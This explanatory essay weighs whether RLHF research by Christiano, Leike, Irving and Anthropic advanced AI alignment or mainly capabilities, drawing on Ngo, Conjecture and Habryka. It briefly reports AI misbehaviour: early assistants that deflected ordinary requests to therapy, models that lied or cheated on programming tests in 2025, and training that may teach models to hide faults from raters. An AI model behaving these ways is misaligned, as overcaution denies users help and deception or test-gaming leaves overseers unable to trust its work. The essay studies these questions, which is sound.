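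The criterion still leaves researchers to judge their own arguments. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls OpenAI co-founder John Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly on the grounds that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Schulman had identified a real failure and a plausible remedy, so it is hard to see how Christiano's criterion would have excluded the project. WebGPT also made a language model better at answering questions, which any developer would have wanted.

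Christiano was fairly relaxed about which research he favoured. He remained enthusiastic about straightforward improvements to RLHF, such as combining human and AI feedback, or training a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. He expected this work to keep making AI more useful and to attract the same objections as before, but he "tentatively" thought it was beneficial overall.

### What he conceded

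One reason to develop RLHF early was to let researchers start sooner on what came next. Christiano's most important concession, made in the discussion below the essay, was that most of this follow-up work had not gone very well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, to produce interesting results with debate and with task decomposition, which splits a hard task into parts that people can check. He "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger.

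The safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked with smaller models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. It removes much of the value of starting early, though it doesn't show that the work did harm. Christiano also told critics that RLHF did limited damage because somebody would have developed it anyway, but the same fact limits how much good he can claim for it.

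In the same discussion, Christiano said the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-motivated people training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". He did not accept that argument, but he found it a more interesting disagreement. He meant that the decision to help build large language models at all might have mattered more than the method used to fine-tune them.

At OpenAI, RLHF research is hard to separate from the training of larger language models. Christiano noted that the RLHF team had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models while the company was developing GPT-2. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei justified larger models in significant part by arguing that they would help alignment research, and in 2019 Amodei spoke of wanting a model strong enough to discuss human values with the people giving it feedback. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported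 scaling up GPT-2. But if Amodei's stated reason was sincere, the wish to study human feedback helped motivate training larger models, which Christiano considered the more serious charge.

Later in 2023, in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano whether alignment research is also capabilities research. Christiano largely agreed. He described AI technology as a "basket" that includes both a system's abilities and some success at getting it to do what people want. Getting better at the latter makes AI more usable, and so contributes to every harm that usable AI can cause. One of his examples was authoritarian government, because even a dictator now depends on the cooperation of many people, and obedient AI systems could remove that dependence.

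Christiano therefore accepted that someone who considers AI harmful on balance, even leaving aside the risk that AI systems seize power, could reasonably oppose alignment research. But he cared enough about that risk to think the work worthwhile. He thought people who wanted to slow AI down should restrict computing power or capabilities research first, because giving up alignment research was one of the most damaging ways to do it.

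Christiano's other argument for the trade is less convincing. He told Patel that if faster progress were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, then alignment research could never do more harm than good by speeding AI up. This does not follow, because a project could make a small advance in alignment but bring dangerous systems forward by several years, in which other researchers would have made more progress than the project did. The argument works only if the safety benefit is large compared with the acceleration, which critics of RLHF dispute.

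### Whether he retreated

Ngo gives Christiano "some credit" for writing the retrospective, but considers its arguments "very defensive" and not an attempt at a neutral evaluation of what he did right and wrong. This is a fair description of the essay itself, which lists the benefits of Christiano's work and then explains why none of the objections persuades him. He estimated his own contribution to AI progress only in the later footnote, and admitted his hundredfold error only after a commenter challenged him. But the admission is specific and damages his own case, which is unusual in purely defensive writing.

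Ngo also criticises Christiano's conduct. He says he can find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, and adds that he did no better himself. In September 2026, when Christiano announced his return to OpenAI in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Ngo objected that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave "in low-integrity ways". This criticism might be a reason to read the retrospective with suspicion, but it doesn't show which of the retrospective's arguments are wrong.

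Christiano still defended RLHF in a 2023 interview with TIME, again calling it "a very early and natural step" and saying he had gone to OpenAI partly to implement basic work "that really should happen". He had expected since 2015 that the simple version would run into difficulties, so he was not retreating from an earlier claim that RLHF would be enough. In the essay, he argued that the early work fixed some basic alignment problems and helped researchers approach harder ones, but he rejected the broader idea that any improvement in RLHF is an improvement in alignment.

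Ngo's strongest objection to this defence is that, to a first approximation, the promised next stage "never came". He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising advanced AI, and neither got very far. Anthropic, an AI company founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, replaced some human feedback with feedback from AI systems. Christiano had hoped for combinations of human and AI judgement, so he could reasonably count this as a continuation of his plan. Ngo does not count it as one, because he thinks Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems without finding a principled way for people to verify the results.

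## The view that usefulness is part of alignment

Christiano treated the commercial effects of RLHF as a downside, but argued that it was a small one. Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 paper, reasoned instead that an alignment method protects nobody unless AI companies use it, and that companies are more likely to use a method that improves their products. On this view, the fact that RLHF helped to sell ChatGPT counts in its favour.

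Leike had worked on RLHF at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. By July 2023 he was leading OpenAI's new "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years, and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, to find out how to align AI systems much smarter than people.

### What Leike concluded from InstructGPT

In a 2023 interview, Leike said that when he started the 2017 project, he thought it would probably not work as well as it did in the time available. InstructGPT then went far better than he had hoped. He took both results as evidence that alignment is tractable. He reasoned that a failure to align even the language models of the day should have made everyone more pessimistic, so success should make people more optimistic.

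That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much more optimistic to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that aligning superhuman AI is tractable, and would have given InstructGPT a 90% chance of succeeding if it is and a 70% chance if it isn't. InstructGPT's success should then raise their estimate from 50% to only about 56%. Someone who expects serious problems to appear only in superhuman systems would choose figures closer together than 90% and 70%, so the success would raise their estimate even less.

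Leike did not think RLHF would be enough. He told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that it "just won't scale", because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing. He regarded scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work, as a natural continuation of RLHF. He planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and have it work out how to align its successors.

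When asked whether releasing ChatGPT had increased the risk of extinction, he said the question was hard to answer, but that a somewhat later release would probably have been better. He thought the public would have discovered anyway how good language models were, and he was glad that ChatGPT had brought attention to alignment.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, posted in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Leike explained why adoption matters. An alignment tax is any extra burden that comes with making a system aligned. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes persuading or coordinating developers to accept the tax from finding methods that reduce it. Leike's post is mostly about reducing it.

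A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in benchmark scores, but Leike preferred to ask how much more computation the aligned model needs to make up the loss. If $C_{\text{aligned}}$ and $C_{\text{unaligned}}$ are the amounts of computation the two models need to perform equally well on a task, the tax is

$$T = \left(\frac{C_{\text{aligned}}}{C_{\text{unaligned}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

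An aligned model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computation of the unaligned model, so the tax is 100%. Leike also considered a model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks, and put the tax at 40%. His own definition gives 30%, because the unaligned model also has to answer those tasks once, so the aligned model uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much computation.

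A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers, labellers, software and computation. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The extra training took little computation, so much of the expense was presumably people's time. Most of the expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the tax is proportionally smaller for larger models.

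The third kind is delay. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but when Leike wrote the post, he thought the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. He warned that this saving would not last because future models would need different techniques.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not have been the reason.

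Leike thought the alignment tax on language models was often negative. Base models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", and standard benchmarks largely miss this problem. He suspected that most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even one given much more computation. But he noted that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might impose their own tax by blocking legitimate requests. Customers clearly wanted the part of alignment that made models help with their own tasks.

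Leike also thought a high tax would be acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research, because it need not compete for customers. If its work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% performance tax would raise that to 11%. He thought such a system could be worth using even if alignment made it ten or perhaps a hundred times more expensive to run. Commercial appeal therefore matters less to his long-term plan than to the case for RLHF.

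### Anthropic's assistant as an experiment

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic made usefulness part of alignment by calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They observed that most alignment research was theoretical, concerned specialised systems or tested one technique on part of the problem. They argued that researchers should tackle a problem directly when they can, unless they have a good reason not to, and that capable language models now made this possible. If a general assistant could be made to meet the three criteria, researchers would have a baseline for studying more advanced systems. Persistent failure would be a reason for more caution about building larger models.

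Askell and colleagues first tried a method that needed no training. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and placed all 4,600 words before each request. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, larger models given this prompt did better on questions about harmlessness, apparently because they inferred how such an assistant would behave. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones.

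The next step was RLHF, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. Contractors talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to give harmful replies low scores. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not first fine-tune its models on human demonstrations.

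Both papers compared models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with and without the alignment method:

| Source | Method | Test | Smaller models | 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Prompt | Writing Python functions | Worse | Better |
| Askell and colleagues | Prompt | Predicting a missing word in a story | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
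| Bai and colleagues | RLHF | Average of seven language tests, with no worked examples | Worse | Better |
| Bai and colleagues | RLHF | Writing Python functions | Mostly worse | Modestly better |

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the language-test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters, an "alignment tax," and raised those of larger models, an "alignment bonus." When the tests included worked examples, though, RLHF left the larger models' scores about the same. They pointed out that a team working only with small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and that alignment researchers may therefore need models close to the most advanced available. This argument also gives safety researchers a reason to build large models, and Christiano considered building them a more serious charge against OpenAI's safety team than its work on RLHF.

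Model size may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic collected its feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better. Size also can't explain why OpenAI measured a tax on InstructGPT, which was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model. InstructGPT's remaining losses were on translation and two reading tests, none of which were among Anthropic's seven tests. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reported a "severe alignment tax" after training on a different set of preferences. The model scored lower on a collection of language tasks than it had after supervised fine-tuning. The loss was smaller when the reward applied different standards to different types of question, so the size of the tax depends partly on what developers reward.

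Bai and colleagues also reported limits to the bonus. A simple prompt improved their base programming model slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF did not help when the prompt contained faulty code, although they thought a fully aligned model would try to write correct code anyway.

### Helpfulness without harmlessness

The three criteria sometimes conflict. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on judgements of helpfulness and tested them on judgements of harmlessness. These models chose the correct reply much less often than chance, and models trained only on harmlessness did just as badly on helpfulness. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both qualities, and larger models did this better.

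Helpfulness and harmlessness were difficult to combine at first. Early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure, because refusing or deflecting easily earned a high score for harmlessness. Contractors had only picked out the worse reply to a harmful request, so the data contained little about what a good reply would be. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more requests for ordinary help during reinforcement learning. It hoped eventually to train what the team called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain what was wrong with a harmful request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

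These results complicate the claim that alignment pays for itself. A company deciding whether to make its assistant harmless would compare it with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which it could also sell, rather than with a base model. Contractors judging helpfulness alone preferred the purely helpful assistant, so by this comparison harmlessness training still reduced helpfulness, even if RLHF as a whole increased it. Bai and colleagues expected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to diminish in larger models but not to disappear.

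Bai and colleagues also worried that their methods might make models aligned only "on the surface". In one example, the model gave a plausible history of the word "gaol" with subtle mistakes that most readers would not notice without looking it up. Human raters can't penalise such errors if they don't notice them. Still, they described aligned behaviour as "just another capability", and argued that there was little reason to release a model without training it for alignment.

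Askell and colleagues had already admitted that their comparisons of training methods might help people improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety". They also worried that developers could train obedient systems for censorship or oppression, or treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness. But they thought that understanding how models work was necessary for safety, and that whoever deployed a model was responsible for how it behaved.

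### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) makes the general argument for methods that improve both safety and capability. It assumes that the commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to stop. A safety method that doesn't make AI less capable would then be good, but one that makes it more capable would be better, because even companies indifferent to safety would have to use it to keep up. The ideal method would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and be indispensable to anyone trying to build AGI.

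The post's main example is RLHF, though the post concedes that the method is imperfect and probably won't scale. RLHF makes models less toxic and less willing to help with dangerous tasks, and all the leading companies use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

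Several commenters disputed the word "negative". One argued that RLHF improves performance only because raters usually reward helpfulness along with harmlessness, and that rewarding helpfulness alone would not make the model less capable. Anthropic's results support this. Another commenter distinguished how alignment work affects usefulness on average from how hard it is to build safe, transformative AI compared with dangerous AI. Alignment work could make today's products better even if the easiest way to build an extremely powerful system remained dangerous.

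The most serious objection came from a commenter who argued, much as Wentworth had in 2022, that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. The commenter added that researchers who judge alignment by a model's visible behaviour will conclude that the problem is nearly solved and stop working on the rest of it. The commenter considered commercial demand for such a method a large positive tax, because companies profit from making the real problem harder to see. The commenter also argued that RLHF makes AI more valuable and so encourages companies to build more of it.

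The post's defenders replied that without a method like RLHF, advanced models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or a bomb. They said they had never claimed that good behaviour in current models meant the larger problem was nearly solved. The commenter then questioned whether such misuse threatens human survival, since new technologies usually bring harms as well as benefits.

Both sides could be right about what they were measuring, since RLHF might improve current models and still reduce the chance that people solve the larger problem. But the objection weakens the argument from adoption, because customers pay for behaviour they can observe. If one company fixes a fault and another trains its model to conceal the same fault, their products may sell equally well. Commercial success can show that a method makes AI more useful, but finding concealed faults requires other means.

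### Irving's reassessment

Geoffrey Irving built the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models and later led an alignment team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, where he officially started in April 2024. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that technical safety work in AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI".

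He had hoped that the safety benefits would outweigh the acceleration. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but living with them day to day had made him uneasy, and he was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall. He did not single out RLHF or say he regretted it. His admission matters because he had done this kind of work at two leading companies and had little to gain from conceding that it sped up AI.

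Irving also doubted how much alignment research could achieve in time. He wrote that every existing safety approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and that progress on many known problems had been slow. He told TIME that companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". If he is right, economic pressure will lead companies to adopt the alignment methods that are convenient for them and neglect the rest.

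Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI* (2026) as he prepared to leave and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He still considered technical progress too slow. He had once believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but now called this "a bad take". He thought the companies' safety teams were limited to a narrow range of strategies by groupthink, company culture and a preference for work that companies are best placed to do, and he was unsure those strategies would be enough.

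### Whether usefulness and safety stay linked

Defenders who justify RLHF by its adoption have to show that usefulness and safety will remain linked as AI systems become more powerful. The link is easy to see in a model that ignores instructions, because customers notice the fault and pay for a model that doesn't have it. It is less obvious for a system that plans a company's finances or conducts research that nobody can fully check. Such a system could satisfy its users without doing what they would want if they understood what it was doing.

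Leike's confidence in the link has gone down and then up. In early 2025, when he was at Anthropic, developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests. He became nervous enough to write an internal memo. In January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, he said the memo had not aged well. Models released later in 2025 had done much better on automated tests of misbehaviour, and he was more optimistic than ever. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise says that more capable models are more aligned by several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes.

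Leike's view of superhuman systems has changed much less. In 2026 he still called their alignment an unsolved problem, and said that researchers were working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. Alignment research is such a task, but he hoped to automate it by concentrating on the parts whose results people can measure and by having models repeat their most interesting experiments many times. A reader objected that copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same errors of judgement, with no independent researchers to catch them.

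Leike also acknowledged that the techniques that made Anthropic's model Claude better behaved could also make it behave worse. He thought it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as intelligent and just as good at acting on its own. If he is right, a model can be capable without good aims, and whether developers give it good aims depends on what they choose to reward and what their customers can notice.

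## The view that it was capabilities work

Leike and the critics of RLHF agree that it made language models easier to sell. Leike counts this in its favour. The critics think RLHF brought money and competitors into the development of a dangerous technology, and they hold safety researchers partly responsible.

Critics of RLHF object to different things. Wentworth complained in 2022 that training on approval teaches models to hide their faults, which would matter even if chatbots had never become commercial products. After ChatGPT, critics mostly complained that RLHF sped up AI development. Some also suspect that researchers found safety reasons for work they wanted to do anyway.

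### Habryka's charge

Habryka made the commercial argument in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's retrospective. Christiano had written that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income. Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's release, because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano gave more credit to a stronger underlying model and an interface that anyone could use.

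Habryka blamed ChatGPT for a race between Google and Microsoft. He was worried about the money this attracted and also about the two companies involved, which he considered much less careful than the specialised AI companies. He expected AI to become harder to regulate once two such large firms had committed to it. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, because large firms often support rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

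He also objected to how RLHF's advocates had defended it. By his account, they had denied that it was removing an obstacle to commercialisation, but had also said that their work mattered because it might well not happen without them. So he thought they could hardly excuse the consequences afterwards by saying that somebody else would have developed RLHF.

Christiano gave John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as an example of someone who would have made something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and would not have done the work if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was helping to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. But in 2022 Christiano had said that better arguments against WebGPT, which Schulman also worked on, would probably have prevented that project. This gives Habryka some support,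 because it suggests that some of the people who would supposedly have done the work anyway were colleagues who listened to safety arguments, and that their decisions depended partly on what Christiano told them.

Christiano traced his dispute with Habryka to a broader disagreement about how technology develops. He tends to think fundamentals decide it, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance and particular decisions. Someone who shares Christiano's view will expect another team to do almost any work that one team leaves undone, and will find it hard to blame whoever does it first.

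### Conjecture's burden of proof

The AI company Conjecture answered the same retrospective in February 2023 with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10% should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. Conjecture accepted that this might sometimes be necessary, but wanted much stronger evidence than researchers usually offered.

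One argument it rejected was that others would soon have done the same work. Markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to the person who has it can therefore go unused for a long time.

Conjecture added that a small advance made early can bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted. This is only partly right. If capability doubles every year and one discovery raises it by 10%, every later level of capability arrives $\log_2 1.1 \approx 0.14$ years sooner, or about 50 days. The capability gained from the discovery keeps growing, but a catastrophe comes only about 50 days sooner, whether it was one year away or twenty.

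A discovery speeds AI up more if it raises the rate of growth. If ten doublings remain and progress becomes 10% faster, the last doubling comes about 11 months early. Habryka's argument about investment gives a reason to expect a faster rate, so Conjecture's conclusion is much stronger if he is right. Conjecture also pointed out that many researchers might each dismiss their own contribution as small, yet together speed AI up a great deal.

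Conjecture also disputed the argument from overhangs. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power or a model's hidden abilities, that developers could later exploit quickly. Christiano had argued that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about the technique a few years before it spread widely. After it became public, AI companies trained models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture thought the delay had drastically slowed progress.

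In the comments on *What just happened?*, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled pressing EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise RLHF. The commenter could not tell whether the silence had made any difference, and might not do the same again.

Conjecture compared arguments for advancing capabilities to arguments for stealing. Most people accept that theft is sometimes justified, but they are suspicious when the thief keeps the money. AI researchers can earn investment, prestige and publications by advancing capabilities, so they will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement. Conjecture therefore thought the case for advancing capabilities should be "overwhelming".

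Almost no practical research on current models could meet that standard, because better-behaved models are nearly always more useful. Christiano thought it unwise in any case to slow AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would make people oppose new ones. The comparison fits a campaign to keep AI unhelpful better than it fits Conjecture's request that safety researchers not make the improvements themselves.

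A commenter on *What just happened?* later stated the objection more precisely. Companies have their own reasons to fix faults that everyone can see. If safety researchers help fix those faults sooner, people get no more time to benefit from the solution, and the researchers lose years they could have spent on harder problems that companies ignore. Another participant pointed out that a company may want to fix a fault long before it is alarming enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution. Early work on such a fault could therefore still give people extra time with a solution before AI becomes dangerous.

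### Ngo's history of the field

In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, Ngo writes about former colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, and sometimes about himself. He argues that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that their community failed to hold them accountable, though he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and thinks that people who show it should not have great power.

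He begins with a change in how researchers chose projects. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit associated with Yudkowsky, worked on what they couldn't solve even if the alignment problem were far simpler, and they avoided tying their research directly to applications. Effective altruism, a movement that judges actions largely by their expected consequences, then became more influential in the field. Researchers increasingly justified a project by saying it would advance alignment more than capabilities, an aim known as differential progress. Judging this requires guessing what would happen without the project. Many guesses are plausible, so someone who already wants to do the work can choose one that supports it.

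In Ngo's account, Christiano did the most to persuade the field to take a more practical approach. He proposed studying how to align "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build with methods like today's, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have confirmed Christiano's view that such methods could go far and that progress would be fairly gradual. But Christiano then joined OpenAI, where others gave very different reasons for the same projects. People took his good predictions as evidence for the company's whole strategy, and he did not correct them in public.

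In the comments, Ngo gave a deliberately simplified account of what happened next. MIRI and, early on, Christiano worked directly on the hard parts of alignment. At OpenAI, Christiano did work meant to help people solve those hard parts later, and others came to see it as a central example of alignment research. Amodei scaled up language models to help with work like Christiano's, which gave him a reputation for caring about alignment, and that reputation helped him build Anthropic. Each justification depended on the one before it, and nobody publicly checked whether the later work helped with the original problem.

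Ngo concludes that researchers should stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important. His evidence for this history includes published papers, his own memories and a good deal of inference about motives.

### The published evidence

*What just happened?* claims that "very little" distinguishes OpenAI's RLHF papers from the work a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done. Ngo points to a gap between Christiano's theory and his engineering. Christiano's arguments for iterated amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers all added reinforcement learning on top of imitation to improve performance.

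The papers show that the engineering served both purposes, but they can't show which purpose the team had. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended doing RLHF before debate. He wrote in reply to Ngo that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether the debate helped or the human judgements alone produced the improvement. A researcher interested only in capabilities might never have needed that comparison, but would have built the same baseline.

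Ngo's evidence from outside OpenAI is stronger. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to the first GPT models, and its small group working seriously towards AGI preferred agents that acted in virtual worlds. Irving arrived from OpenAI and, with Jack Rae, began work in 2020 on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as a way of improving alignment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

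Anthropic's first paper also supports Ngo's view. Askell and colleagues called their project an attempt to tackle alignment directly, but they built a new assistant to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor a direct attack on the alignment problem. Askell and colleagues could answer that they needed an assistant to test alignment methods on, but that reasoning would justify building almost any system.

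Ngo also thinks the word "harmless" made alignment research political. He examines six kinds of harm that Anthropic listed in later work on provoking models into bad behaviour. He calls three ideological, including social bias and offensive language, and says censors commonly use two others, disinformation and falsehood, as pretexts. Only the sixth, leaks of personal data, seems clearly neutral to him. This criticism is separate from the charge that RLHF was capabilities research, but in both cases the complaint is that a label had come to cover whatever a company wanted from its product.

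All three companies were developing something like ChatGPT in 2022, and people motivated by alignment were deeply involved at each one. Ngo thinks this undermines the excuse that someone else would have released a chatbot anyway, because the people most likely to do so were using the same excuse. He calls the result a "colossal coordination failure". The involvement of alignment people at all three companies also fills a gap in Habryka's argument. He had said that Anthropic, with many former OpenAI employees, was the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up RLHF before ChatGPT. He overlooked Sparrow, but a former OpenAI safety researcher had led that project too.

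Anthropic did not release Claude before ChatGPT. According to Amodei, the company had a usable chatbot but held it back for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for waiting, but some commenters wished it had released Claude first, because it might then have had the public influence that OpenAI gained.

### The dispute over overhangs

Ngo is particularly critical of overhang arguments. He quotes Christiano defending both RLHF and greater investment in language-model agents by arguing that early progress would slow later progress. Such arguments depend on something else, such as a shortage of computer chips, eventually limiting the pace, but others in the safety community were finding reasons to ease those limits too. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to work on.

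He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. If that happens, using up spare hardware early will have brought a sudden acceleration closer instead of preventing it.

Several commenters thought he had misunderstood the argument. Its defenders had always accepted that dangerous AI would arrive sooner, but they expected progress to be slower once AI was nearly dangerous, because less hardware would exist by then. They thought that slower period would be the most useful time for alignment research and regulation. Progress could be slower even if AI improved only its own software, since it would have fewer chips to run on. But one defender conceded that impressive demonstrations also attract investment in hardware. ChatGPT was such a demonstration, so RLHF may have helped to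 create the conditions it was supposed to prevent. Another commenter thought the fastest software progress would now probably coincide with the fastest hardware growth, in which case the early acceleration came at nearly the worst time. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's record, also found the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked" in retrospect.

### Two mistakes

Ngo got at least two pieces of evidence wrong. He originally cited OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, as evidence that Amodei would publish even research that directly sped up AI. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the paper's senior author, and *What just happened?* now marks the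 claim as retracted.

Ngo's other mistake remains. He argues that RLHF mattered more than Christiano admits, citing labellers' preference for a small InstructGPT model over a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. He says the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, but it had not, so the comparison doesn't prove his point.

### Hao and Mallaby

*What just happened?* quotes two journalists who tell a similar story about OpenAI. One of them, Karen Hao, reports in *Empire of AI* Amodei's view that OpenAI should look for systems posing some of the difficulties of AGI and learn to handle those first. She argues that this made sense only if AGI was inevitable, and that OpenAI used the same assumption for years to justify building more powerful models. She thinks the race was far from inevitable and could have started only at OpenAI, with its wealthy founders, its unusual ideology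 and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she underrates the steady growth in computing power, which would have made large language models possible elsewhere.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby calls the scaling that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Mallaby was referring to the enlargement of GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. Mallaby has better evidence about Irving. Irving recalled that the OpenAI team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". When he moved to DeepMind, he knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not openly tell his new colleagues this, but Mallaby credits him with convincing them that they had to catch up.

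Both accounts support the claim that safety arguments helped start a race. But the passages Ngo quotes are about larger models and contain little about human feedback.

### What Ngo remembers

Ngo relies mostly on memory for the claim that the community did not challenge powerful people. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power, an argument Altman also made in a blog post. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power that he had seemed worried about. Ngo fully accepted only then that Altman had been lying about his motives, and he now thinks he had avoided the thought because it was uncomfortable. When he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that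 he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks for fear of alienating OpenAI.

These memories are credible partly because they embarrass him, and others who were there support some of them. A commenter who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018 recalled that staff were told to dismiss questions about extinction from AI as unhelpful science-fiction alarmism. Months of internal lobbying eased the policy. The commenter blamed the resistance on middle managers who did not understand the technology, rather than on senior leadership.

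The former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered objecting when colleagues made the safety case for WebGPT. So some people at OpenAI challenged these arguments, but apparently in private, where outsiders deciding whether to trust the company could not hear them.

### Inferences about motive

Ngo believes that many people in the field want to do something that feels important, and favour arguments that let them do so. He includes himself, and says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But he says he can't tell which contributors to Anthropic's first paper sincerely thought they were helping alignment more than capabilities.

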